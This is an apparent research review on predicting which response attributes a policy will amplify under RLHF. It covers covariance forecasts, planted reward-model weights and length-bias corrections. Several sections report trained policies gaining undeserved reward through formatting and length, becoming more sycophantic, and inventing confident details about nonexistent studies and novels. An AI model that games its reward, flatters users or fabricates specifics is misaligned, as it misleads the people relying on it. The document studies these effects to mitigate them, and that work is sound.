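Rewriting experiments such as RATE estimate how much one attribute adds to a response's score, but a developer about to train a policy on that score usually wants to know which attributes the policy will write more of. The confounded slope from a regression on a single attribute can predict this better than the counterfactual effect, provided the analyst measures the slope on the policy's own responses.

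### Why an attribute moves with its covariance

According to the rule in the first section, a small training step changes the average amount of an attribute by about its covariance with the score, times the size of the step $\eta$. To see why, consider a single prompt. To a first approximation, the step multiplies the probability of response $y$ by $1 + \eta\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score on that prompt. The average amount of an attribute $f$ then becomes

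$$\mathbb{E}\big[f\,(1 + \eta\,(r - \bar r))\big] = \mathbb{E}[f] + \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r).$$

To see what goes into this covariance, suppose again that the score depends on length $L$ and thoroughness $T$, with weights $b_L$ and $b_T$, and that the remainder is uncorrelated with both. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L, r) = b_L\,\mathrm{Var}(L) + b_T\,\mathrm{Cov}(L, T).$$

A counterfactual effect of length captures only $b_L$. The second term arises because training acts on whole responses, so making thorough responses more common also makes their typical length more common. The covariance equals the variance of length times the slope from a regression on length alone, so the omitted-attribute bias in that slope belongs in the forecast.

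In the first section's example, long responses averaged 1.2 points more than short ones even though the reward model ignored length. Half of the responses were long, so the variance of that attribute was 0.25 and its covariance with the score was 0.3. A training step of size 0.1 should therefore raise the share of long responses from 50% to 53%, and the exact calculation gives the same figure.

The variance matters as much as the slope. Suppose that closing summaries and lists of external resources are each associated with a one-point higher score, and that 39% of a policy's responses have a summary but only 3% have a resource list. The variances are 0.24 and 0.03, so the summary's frequency would rise by about eight times as many percentage points in the first training steps. An attribute that the policy never produces has no variance and can't spread this way, however large its effect on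 the score.

A regression with several attributes can make the same forecast. The analyst multiplies each weight by the covariance of its attribute with length and adds up the results. With least squares, the total equals $\mathrm{Cov}(L, r)$ for any list of attributes that includes length, even if the list omits something important, because the bias in the weights exactly offsets the missing attributes. The same calculation with counterfactual effects is guaranteed to work only if the list is complete and the effects are additive.

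### Attributes that spread without raising the score

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an exact version of this result for any training update. The change in an attribute equals its covariance with the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how traits change under natural selection. The paper calls an attribute a hitchhiker if it spreads or declines even though the reward does not target it.

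The first demonstration of this used an artificial policy that chose among 16 possible responses to each of 512 prompts. Each response had a hidden quality level, and only that level affected its chance of earning a reward. Some responses also had an arbitrary trait, which was made more common among high-quality responses in some runs and less common in others. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when it correlated positively with quality and declined when it correlated negatively, although the reward rule was the same in every run.

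A second experiment trained a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. A hint that is right more than 25% of the time is better than a random guess, so following it correlates with higher reward. When the training hints were right at least half of the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, the hints had almost no influence on the model by the end of training.

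The equation accounted for the change in hint-following to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the hint fully determines the answer. The calculation used each response's probability before and after the update, so it was not a forecast. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened. To forecast a change, a developer would need to replace the new probabilities with something known in advance, and the reward scores are the obvious candidate.

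Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that this replacement is valid when optimization is weak. For a policy that reaches the best trade-off between reward and the penalty $\beta$, the change in an attribute on one prompt is exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(f,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

with both terms computed on the responses of the original policy. When $\beta$ is large, so that the policy stays close to where it started, this is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)/\beta$.

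They tested the direction of this forecast on factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then drew several responses from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more responses, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and less common on the rest. This method selects among finished responses and involves no training, so the result supports the argument about selection but doesn't show that a trained policy would behave the same way.

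### Planting prices in reward models

Wang and colleagues tested the forecast against an alternative based on counterfactual effects, using policies they had trained. They measured these effects by deleting an attribute and calculating the average drop in score, which they call the attribute's "price", a term from Rosen's theory. They measured it for headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources.

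They needed reward models whose attribute weights differed in known ways, so they retrained the original model on its 3,000 preference pairs plus about 3,000 new ones. Most of the new pairs consisted of a response and a copy with one of the four attributes deleted. If the original model scored the intact response $\Delta$ points above the copy, the training label was $\sigma(\Delta)$, the model's implied probability that the intact response is preferred. To raise the weight on headers by four points, they changed the labels on the header pairs to $\sigma(\Delta + 4)$ and left the other labels unchanged. As a placebo, they also retrained a model without changing any labels.

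Four attributes, each with a high or low weight, give sixteen combinations. Wang and colleagues used eight of them, balanced so that a high weight on one attribute appeared equally often with high and low weights on each of the others. This removes collinearity among the planned weight changes, which an analyst of existing reward models can't do. They trained six policies with each of the eight altered models and six with the placebo, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps each.

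Before the first run, they drew 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every policy and scored them with all the reward models. Writing $\Delta r$ for the altered model's score minus the placebo's, the two forecasts for attribute $f_k$ were

$$\text{covariance: } \kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_k, \Delta r), \qquad \text{prices: } \kappa \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(f_k, f_j)\,\Delta p_j,$$

where $\Delta p_j$ is the measured change in the price of one unit of attribute $j$ and $\kappa$ sets the overall size of the response. The price forecast is not naive about correlations. It allows for the fact that responses with headers also tend to have lists, but it only includes the attributes that have a price.

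### What each forecast explained

The table shows how much of the response each forecast explained by the end of training. Length has no price of its own.

| Attribute | Covariance forecast | Price forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

Both forecasts got the direction right in all 20 cases where the predicted sign was the same for every policy. They differed in the predicted sizes, mainly for length. For example, one reward model had lower weights for headers, list markers and summaries. The forecast from the weights was that responses would get shorter by 0.47 standard deviations, because formatted responses tend to be long. The covariance forecast was an increase of 0.62 standard deviations, and the observed increase was 1.28.

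The retraining had evidently changed more than the effects of the four attributes on the score. When Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of deleting a random sentence of content and allowed for its change, the forecast from measured effects improved from 50% to 73%, while the forecast from covariances stayed at 82%. Much of the gap therefore came from an attribute missing from the list. An analyst who computes covariances doesn't have to know which attribute is missing, because $\Delta r$ already includes its effect on the scores.

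Wang and colleagues fixed the forecasts in advance but fitted $\kappa$ for each attribute to the results, so the figures of 82% and 50% measure whether the pattern across reward models was right, not whether the absolute sizes were predictable. The analysis leaves out two of the eight altered models, under a rule set beforehand, because 48% and 30% of the responses from policies trained on them hit the length limit. Including them widens the gap to 83% against 15%.

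In one analysis, which left out length and used a single $\kappa$ for the four priced attributes, the prices explained 69% and the covariances 38%. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to resource lists, which were so rare that they responded on a different scale from the other attributes. With a separate $\kappa$ for each attribute, the two forecasts differed by only six percentage points. The case for covariances over prices therefore depends heavily on length, the attribute that developers most often worry about but can't delete.

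In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues switched three of the policies from the original reward model to one of three real upgrades. Two were built on Qwen models and trained on 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, and the third was built on a Llama model and trained on 20,000. They kept the values of $\kappa$ from the earlier runs, so they forecast absolute sizes too. The covariance forecast explained 66% of the response and correctly predicted all seven stable directions. When they refitted $\kappa$ to these runs, covariances explained 77% and prices explained 30%. Under the Llama model, headers increased about three and a half times as much as predicted.

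All these forecasts are about the effect of a change in reward. The policies had already trained for 600 steps on the original reward model and would have kept changing without any edit, so Wang and colleagues compared each run with the placebo or with continued training on the original. If the covariance between length and $\Delta r$ is zero, the edit should make no difference to length, but responses may still get longer or shorter as training continues. Weights from a decomposition of the new model's scores alone are not enough to forecast the edit's effect. The analyst has to decompose the score differences between the two models, or compute both sets of weights on the same responses and subtract.

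The size of the response also depends on training. If the policies had reached the best trade-off between reward and penalty, $\kappa$ would have been 200, but the fitted values were between 41 and 49. In separate runs, formatting initially changed at nearly the same speed across a fourfold range of penalties. This fits the argument that the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far an attribute moves early in training. A developer can therefore predict the direction and relative size of changes in attributes from one round of scoring, but needs a past run with similar settings to predict how many headers a policy will add.

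### When one attribute's price depends on another

Even a complete list of attributes would not make a forecast based on their weights exact, because the attributes' effects on the score are not additive. On 18,537 responses that had both kinds of formatting, deleting headers and bold lowered the original reward model's score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. If these effects were additive, deleting both kinds would lower the score by 0.202, but the actual drop was 0.485, about 2.4 times as much.

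Subtracting these losses gives the average score of each version of the same responses, relative to the version with no formatting.

| Formatting left in the response | Score relative to plain text |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| List markers only | 0.311 |
| Headers and bold only | 0.457 |
| Both | 0.485 |

List markers add 0.311 to the reward model's score in a response without headers, but only 0.028 in one with headers. Headers add 0.457 without list markers and 0.174 with them. Wang and colleagues call the two attributes substitutes, since either one provides most of the benefit of having both. The 0.174 estimate for headers is therefore far too low for responses without list markers.

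An additive regression gives headers a single weight, which depends on how common lists are. If headers and lists occur independently, that weight is $0.457 - 0.283 \times s$, where $s$ is the share of responses with list markers. It is 0.43 when 10% of responses have lists and 0.20 when 90% do. The weight can therefore fall by half between the audited responses and a trained policy's responses, even though the reward model hasn't changed and no attribute is missing from the regression.

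Part of the interaction may come from how Wang and colleagues edited the responses. When they deleted all formatting at once, they also joined the lines of each list into one paragraph, which they did not do when they deleted only the list markers. Some of the extra loss of 0.283 could therefore be due to the removed line breaks. A fourth version, with the lines joined but the headers kept, would show how much.

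The two larger reward models that served as the standard of quality in these experiments responded differently to the same deletions. Their average score fell by 0.313 when headers were removed, by 0.044 when list markers were removed, and by 0.216 when both were removed. List markers therefore raised the score by 0.044 when headers were present and lowered it by 0.097 when they were absent, so no single weight on list markers can have the right sign in both cases.

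Similar problems arise within a single attribute. The responses contained about 16 headers or bold phrases on average, and the weight of each one was the drop in score from deleting all of them, divided by their number. Adding another bold phrase to a text that already has a dozen probably raises the score by less than that average. Using the effect of deleting a single element instead improved the forecast only slightly, from 50% to 55%.

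### Formatting, length and confident specifics

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, an earlier study by the same group, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured which attributes accompany undeserved reward. They trained a Qwen and a Llama policy, each against a Qwen and a Llama reward model. The two reward models were equally accurate and were trained on preference pairs from the same dataset. The study calls undeserved reward "rent" and defines it as the reward model's score minus the average score from two larger, stronger reward models, with all scores on a common scale.

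Deleting formatting from the final responses showed that it accounted for 35% of the increase in rent when the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward model, and 8% when the Llama policy trained on that same reward model. With the Llama reward model, it accounted for at most 4%. Saying that "reward models overvalue formatting" would therefore be misleading even for two models of equal accuracy. The share also changed during training. For the Qwen policy and reward model, it was −20% at step 100, meaning that the stronger judges valued the formatting more than the reward model did, and it became positive later.

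The estimate for length comes from comparing three training runs of the same policy, which produced responses of different lengths to the same prompt at the same step. The slope of rent on log length, multiplied by the growth in log length over training, accounted for between 0.14 and 0.30 of the increase in rent. The share was largest for the Qwen policy trained on the Llama reward model, where responses grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

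These length shares are correlational, and Wang and colleagues note that they overlap with the formatting shares. If the run with the longer answer also used more headings, the same rent counts towards both shares. The stronger judges' scores rose slightly with length for the Qwen policies but fell for the Llama policies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Qwen policies were adding detail while the Llama policies were padding their answers.

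To separate confidence from correctness, the test used about 300 questions on studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. Any specific detail in an answer is false, and an honest answer is that the model can't verify the item. Correctness therefore can't explain a higher score for confident specifics, whereas it could explain a positive regression weight on confidence. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 or 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, depending on which policy wrote them. The Llama reward model showed no difference on the Qwen policy's answers.

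A second test measured the effect of correctness directly, using 300 real factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Both reward models scored responses that adopted the wrong answer about the same as other responses, with differences from −0.21 to +0.18 standard deviations. The stronger judges scored them 0.40 to 1.43 lower. Correctness had little effect on either reward model's scores in this test, and at least one of the models gave higher scores to confident detail.

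Both tests compare different responses rather than edited copies of the same response. An invented account of a novel's plot is probably longer than an admission of ignorance, so the 0.46 and 0.73 may partly reflect length. The tests rule out correctness as the explanation for the higher scores, but they don't separate the effect of confidence from the effects of other differences between the responses.

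After training, the policies that used the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% and 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95%. No policy became much more or less likely to adopt a suggested wrong answer. The covariance argument predicts this for an attribute with almost no association with the score, even though adopting wrong answers accompanied a large amount of rent.

The Llama reward model's scores showed no preference for or against invention on the Qwen policy's answers, yet training on them reduced that policy's inventions from 83% to 17%. On the Llama policy's answers, the scores seemed to favor invention by 0.56 standard deviations, but inventions fell from 95% to 30%. That 0.56 depends on at most about 15 honest answers. It also isn't a within-prompt covariance, since each policy gave one answer per question, and the training prompts rarely asked about things that don't exist. Both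 policies had learned to avoid answering, typically by explaining how to look the answer up, and they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Habits learned on the training prompts can evidently carry over to other questions, so an analyst should compute covariances on the prompts that the policy will train on.

### How long a forecast lasts

A covariance describes the policy at the moment the analyst samples from it. Shapira and colleagues show that strong optimization can reverse the direction in which the policy changes. Suppose half of a policy's responses to a prompt agree with a mistaken user and half correct the mistake. The corrections all score 1. Of the agreeing responses, 90% score 0 and 10% score 5, so they average 0.5. Judging by these averages, training should reduce agreement. With a penalty of $\beta = 10$, the best policy does agree slightly less often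 than before, 49% of the time. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 1$, it agrees 85% of the time, because optimization greatly increases the share of responses that score 5.

In the forecasting experiments, Wang and colleagues treated rent like any other attribute and used its covariance with $\Delta r$ to rank the six altered reward models by how much they would increase it. The forecast ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed one over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 over steps 160 to 200. The reward model with the best forecast lowered rent by 0.03 standard deviations at first, but by the end it had raised rent by 0.23, more than any of the other five.

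The reversal also occurred with a second training algorithm, but not in the three real upgrades, which kept their order until step 200. The forecasts for formatting and length also still held at step 200. A developer could therefore predict correctly that an edit will reduce headers and still be wrong about whether it will improve the responses. Short trial runs wouldn't have helped, because the ranking observed at step 25 was nearly the opposite of the ranking at step 200.

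Wang and colleagues found that policies moved furthest from their starting point when the edit had lowered the reward for headers, and headers then fell two to three times as much as forecast. To see whether the incentive had changed during training, they trained policies for 400 steps on a reward model with lower rewards for formatting and recomputed the covariance. With a strong penalty, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled. With a weaker one, it had changed sign, and those policies' responses had become 110 to 170 tokens longer than the placebo's. They don't know why the sign changed. A follow-up test also failed to confirm that quality falls as a policy moves further away, so the reason for the reversal in rent is still unknown.

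They recommend repeating the calculation at a checkpoint during training, which again takes only new samples and a round of scoring. It is unclear how often larger systems would need this. All of these forecasting tests used one setup, with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and mostly small reward models, and followed the attributes for only 200 steps after each edit. They also used only attributes that a simple rule can count. Forecasting thoroughness or correctness would require ratings, and any rating error related to the score difference would bias the covariance.

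## What happens when an estimated weight is subtracted from the reward

Developers who find that a reward model scores long responses higher often want to remove this pattern before they train a policy. Retraining the reward model is expensive, so some methods estimate how its scores vary with length and subtract the estimated contribution of length. The estimate comes from decomposing the scores of observed responses, and any confounding in it carries over to the corrected scores.

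### Post-hoc reward calibration

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a score as the sum of two parts,

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\text{length of } y),$$

where $r^*$ is the score they want to recover and $b$ is a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus for a response of 800 characters, they average the scores of all responses of about that length. A refined version fits a line through the nearby points and gives the closest ones the most weight, which produces a smooth curve of score against length. Subtracting the curve from the scores gives the calibrated scores. This takes no new data or training, and one processor can calibrate 300,000 responses in 30 seconds.

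The curve is a nonlinear regression of scores on length alone. It equals the bonus only if responses of different lengths have the same true quality on average. The method therefore assumes that leaving out attributes like thoroughness causes no bias.

### Subtracting a confounded weight

Take the earlier reward model that gives thoroughness a weight of 1 and ignores length, where the two attributes correlate at 0.7. A regression on length alone gives length a weight of 0.7, so the corrected score is

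$$r - 0.7L = T - 0.7L.$$

The correction subtracts 0.7 points for each standard deviation of extra length. A response that is one standard deviation more thorough than another is typically 0.7 standard deviations longer, so it loses $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ points of its one-point lead. This removes about half of the reward for thoroughness, although the reward model never rewarded length. The correction also penalizes padding, which previously had no effect on the score.

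However, the confounded weight is the right one to subtract if the developer only wants to stop responses from getting longer. The corrected score has a covariance of $0.7 - 0.7 = 0$ with length. By the covariance rule, the first steps of training should then leave length unchanged, provided the analyst estimated the weight within prompts on the policy's own responses, but thoroughness increases only about half as fast.

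Lamparth and colleagues point out that a subtraction also changes the spread of the scores, which changes the effect of the penalty $\beta$. Here the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.71, which has the same effect on training as restoring the old spread and raising $\beta$ by 40%. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure this change, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking.

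### Gains from calibration and from editing neurons

Calibration improved accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 percentage points across 33 reward models. The changes for individual models ranged from −1.02 to +9.22, and the models with the strongest preference for length gained the most. A simpler correction, subtracting 0.001 points per character, improved accuracy by 2.18 percentage points. Huang and colleagues also trained language models on preference pairs labeled with calibrated scores. The calibrated labels raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval in all four combinations of language model and reward model.

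Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, try to remove bias inside the network instead. Their method, CIRM, covers five attributes: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They find neurons whose activity correlates strongly with one of these attributes across 500 examples from RewardBench. When the reward model scores a new response, they replace the activity of each of those neurons, less than 2% of the total, with its median.

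They describe the result as a controlled direct effect, the effect of a response on its score when these neurons stay fixed. But they select the neurons by correlation, so confounding can enter here too. A neuron that tracks thoroughness will also correlate with length, and fixing it would remove some of the reward for thoroughness.

Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with calibration on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect responses in different styles. On the Easy split, the correct response is longer or has more formatting. On Normal, the styles match, and on Hard, the incorrect response is longer or has more formatting. The table gives accuracy in percent for FsfairX and for GRM, a reward model with two billion parameters.

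| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM | Calibration | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

Shinoda and colleagues regard calibration's losses on Easy as a harmful trade-off that CIRM mostly avoids, though CIRM does so largely by changing very little. Some loss on Easy is unavoidable when calibration removes a preference for rich style, because that preference helps a reward model there. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three splits, and calibration brought GRM close to that. It overcorrected FsfairX, which became better at recognizing correct responses when they were plainer than the incorrect ones.

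The same trade-off occurs without subtraction. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's errors on the three splits, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy, with almost no change overall.

Shinoda and colleagues also trained Llama and Gemma language models on preference pairs labeled by each version of the two reward models. The table shows results relative to training with the uncorrected reward model, averaged over the four combinations of language model and reward model.

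| Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty per character | +5.4 points | −5.3 points | −22% |
| Calibration | +3.5 points | −2.9 points | −13% |
| CIRM | +2.2 points | +1.4 points | −1% |

Controlling for length can also remove real quality, so the ranking of the methods depends on whether one trusts the ordinary or the length-controlled win rate. CIRM is the only method that improved both on average, but the gains are small. For Gemma with GRM, CIRM slightly lowered the ordinary win rate and the score on MT-Bench, another benchmark.

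### A correlation of zero across prompts

Lamparth and colleagues retested calibration on five reward models by drawing several responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest corrected score. On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all prompts. Within prompts, the correlation became negative for all four state-of-the-art models, and for three of them it was stronger than the original correlation. On grade-school math problems, it became positive for all five models.

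Subtracting an estimated length effect can introduce a length bias among responses to the same prompt, because calibration fits one curve to responses from every prompt. Suppose half of the variance in length lies between prompts, and scores rise by 0.6 points per unit of length from one prompt to another but by only 0.2 among responses to the same prompt. The pooled slope is then 0.4, and subtracting it leaves a slope of −0.2 within prompts. On math problems, the pooled slope may be negative because hard problems tend to get long solutions with low scores. Subtracting it would then give longer solutions a bonus.

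The selected responses' length-controlled win rate improved in two cases and fell in two others, and their accuracy on the math problems dropped by 3.6 points for one reward model. By Lamparth and colleagues' criterion, two of the declines were too large to be noise.

### Why a zero weight on audited responses can mislead

Estimating the weight within prompts would fix the pooling problem, but a correction can still fail when the policy's responses differ from the audited ones. Lamparth and colleagues analyze a correction that subtracts length times its weight from the reward, using the regression weights on the audit distribution, which they call linear reliance. Repeating the regression on the same responses after the correction always gives length a weight of zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, because of the algebra of least squares. This check therefore provides no evidence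 about other responses.

If the reward were an exact weighted sum of the measured attributes, the weights would be the same on any set of responses with enough variation. They change when the reward is nonlinear in an attribute, includes interactions between attributes, or depends on unmeasured attributes. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the reward includes the square of length. The weight on length was 1.0 on audited responses of average length and −1.4 on responses 1.5 standard deviations shorter. With the same reward model and starting policy, subtracting the first weight made the trained policy's responses worse, and subtracting the second made them better.

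A correction can fail even if the weight on length is zero everywhere, because of the attributes that accompany length. Suppose a reward model gives one point each for length, confidence and quality, and the developer cares only about quality. Once the point for length is gone, training also stops favoring whatever tends to accompany length. In Lamparth and colleagues' model, where attributes follow normal distributions, the correction changes the average of any attribute by

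$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{attribute}, \text{length}),$$

with the covariance taken among the starting policy's responses.

The table applies this to four starting policies, with $\beta = 1$. Each change is for a policy trained on the corrected score, relative to one trained on the original score.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Name for the outcome |
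|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audited responses are the same in every row, so any score computed from those responses is also the same.

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" whenever quality fails to improve and another unwanted attribute changes in either direction, so the term can include changes a developer might welcome. In the third row, for example, the correction makes responses less confident than they would be without it. Confidence rises only if longer responses tend to be less confident, perhaps because hedging takes extra words.

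### What the two proofs assume

Lamparth and colleagues use these four cases to prove that no score based on audited responses can always distinguish the four outcomes, even if the analyst knows the true quality of every audited response. The proof requires the audited responses to come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they come from that policy and the analyst knows $\beta$, weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives an estimate of what training will do. They acknowledge this, but note that the estimate is unreliable when the trained policy favors responses that were rare in the sample. The proof constructs cases in which scores fail to distinguish the outcomes, but it doesn't show that such cases are common.

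The sufficiency result states that a developer can identify the outcome by comparing responses from two policies, one trained with the correction and one without, if the developer knows the average true reward and the average of every unwanted attribute for both. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes. The conditions are hard to meet because nobody has a direct measure of true reward for essays or advice, and a judge used in its place may share the reward model's biases.

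The developer also has to list the unwanted attributes in advance, and a change in any other attribute goes unnoticed. Averages can hide changes too, for example if half the responses become more confident and half less. Both results assume that each attribute can vary while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues admit that this is doubtful for some attributes, since a very short response has little room for exclamation marks.

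### A length penalty in training

To test whether a correction can have such side effects in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a Skywork reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. They did four runs of 600 steps at each setting, each with a different random seed.

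As the penalty increased, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy did not change on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, but it fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions. The policy's average stated confidence nevertheless rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a worse guide to correctness, as the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65 (guessing would give 0.5).

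Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. A developer who looked only at length and MMLU would have missed them. How the penalty caused them is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalizing length discourages hedging, which fits the rise in confidence. The much larger loss of accuracy could have a separate cause, such as the policy no longer working through a question before answering.

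The penalty was also a fixed number that they chose, not a weight estimated from scores. The experiment therefore shows that discouraging length can do harm, but not how much harm a typical estimated correction does. It used one small policy and one reward model.

Sycophancy did not change significantly in these runs, although a length penalty could have encouraged it. Lamparth and colleagues had analyzed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt.

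### What published corrections have measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and concluded that none reported enough to show that its mitigation succeeded. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the decline appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' retests. Another twelve reported an improvement on the policy's responses but did not report changes in a stated list of other unwanted attributes. The remaining thirteen did not measure true reward on the policy's responses. None of the 30 measured the resulting policy's confidence.

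This is not evidence that most of the corrections failed, because a method can succeed without meeting the standard, which is strict and newer than the works being assessed. For example, Fein and colleagues' method, which removes bias from a reward model's internal state, is one of the five with a decline, but it still improved results for four of the five reward models in the retest.

Huang and colleagues checked trained policies for a general loss of ability, using AlpacaEval and eight other benchmarks, but they did not check whether the policies had become more confident. Shinoda and colleagues, whose paper is not part of the survey, reported the length of their trained models' responses and tested the models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. In their main comparison of trained models, they did not measure stated confidence, sycophancy, or any of the other four attributes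 that CIRM targets.

When a correction lowers true reward, Lamparth and colleagues recommend retraining with only a fraction of the weight subtracted. If some fraction improves on the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the subtracted part probably included reward for real quality, such as the thoroughness in the example above.
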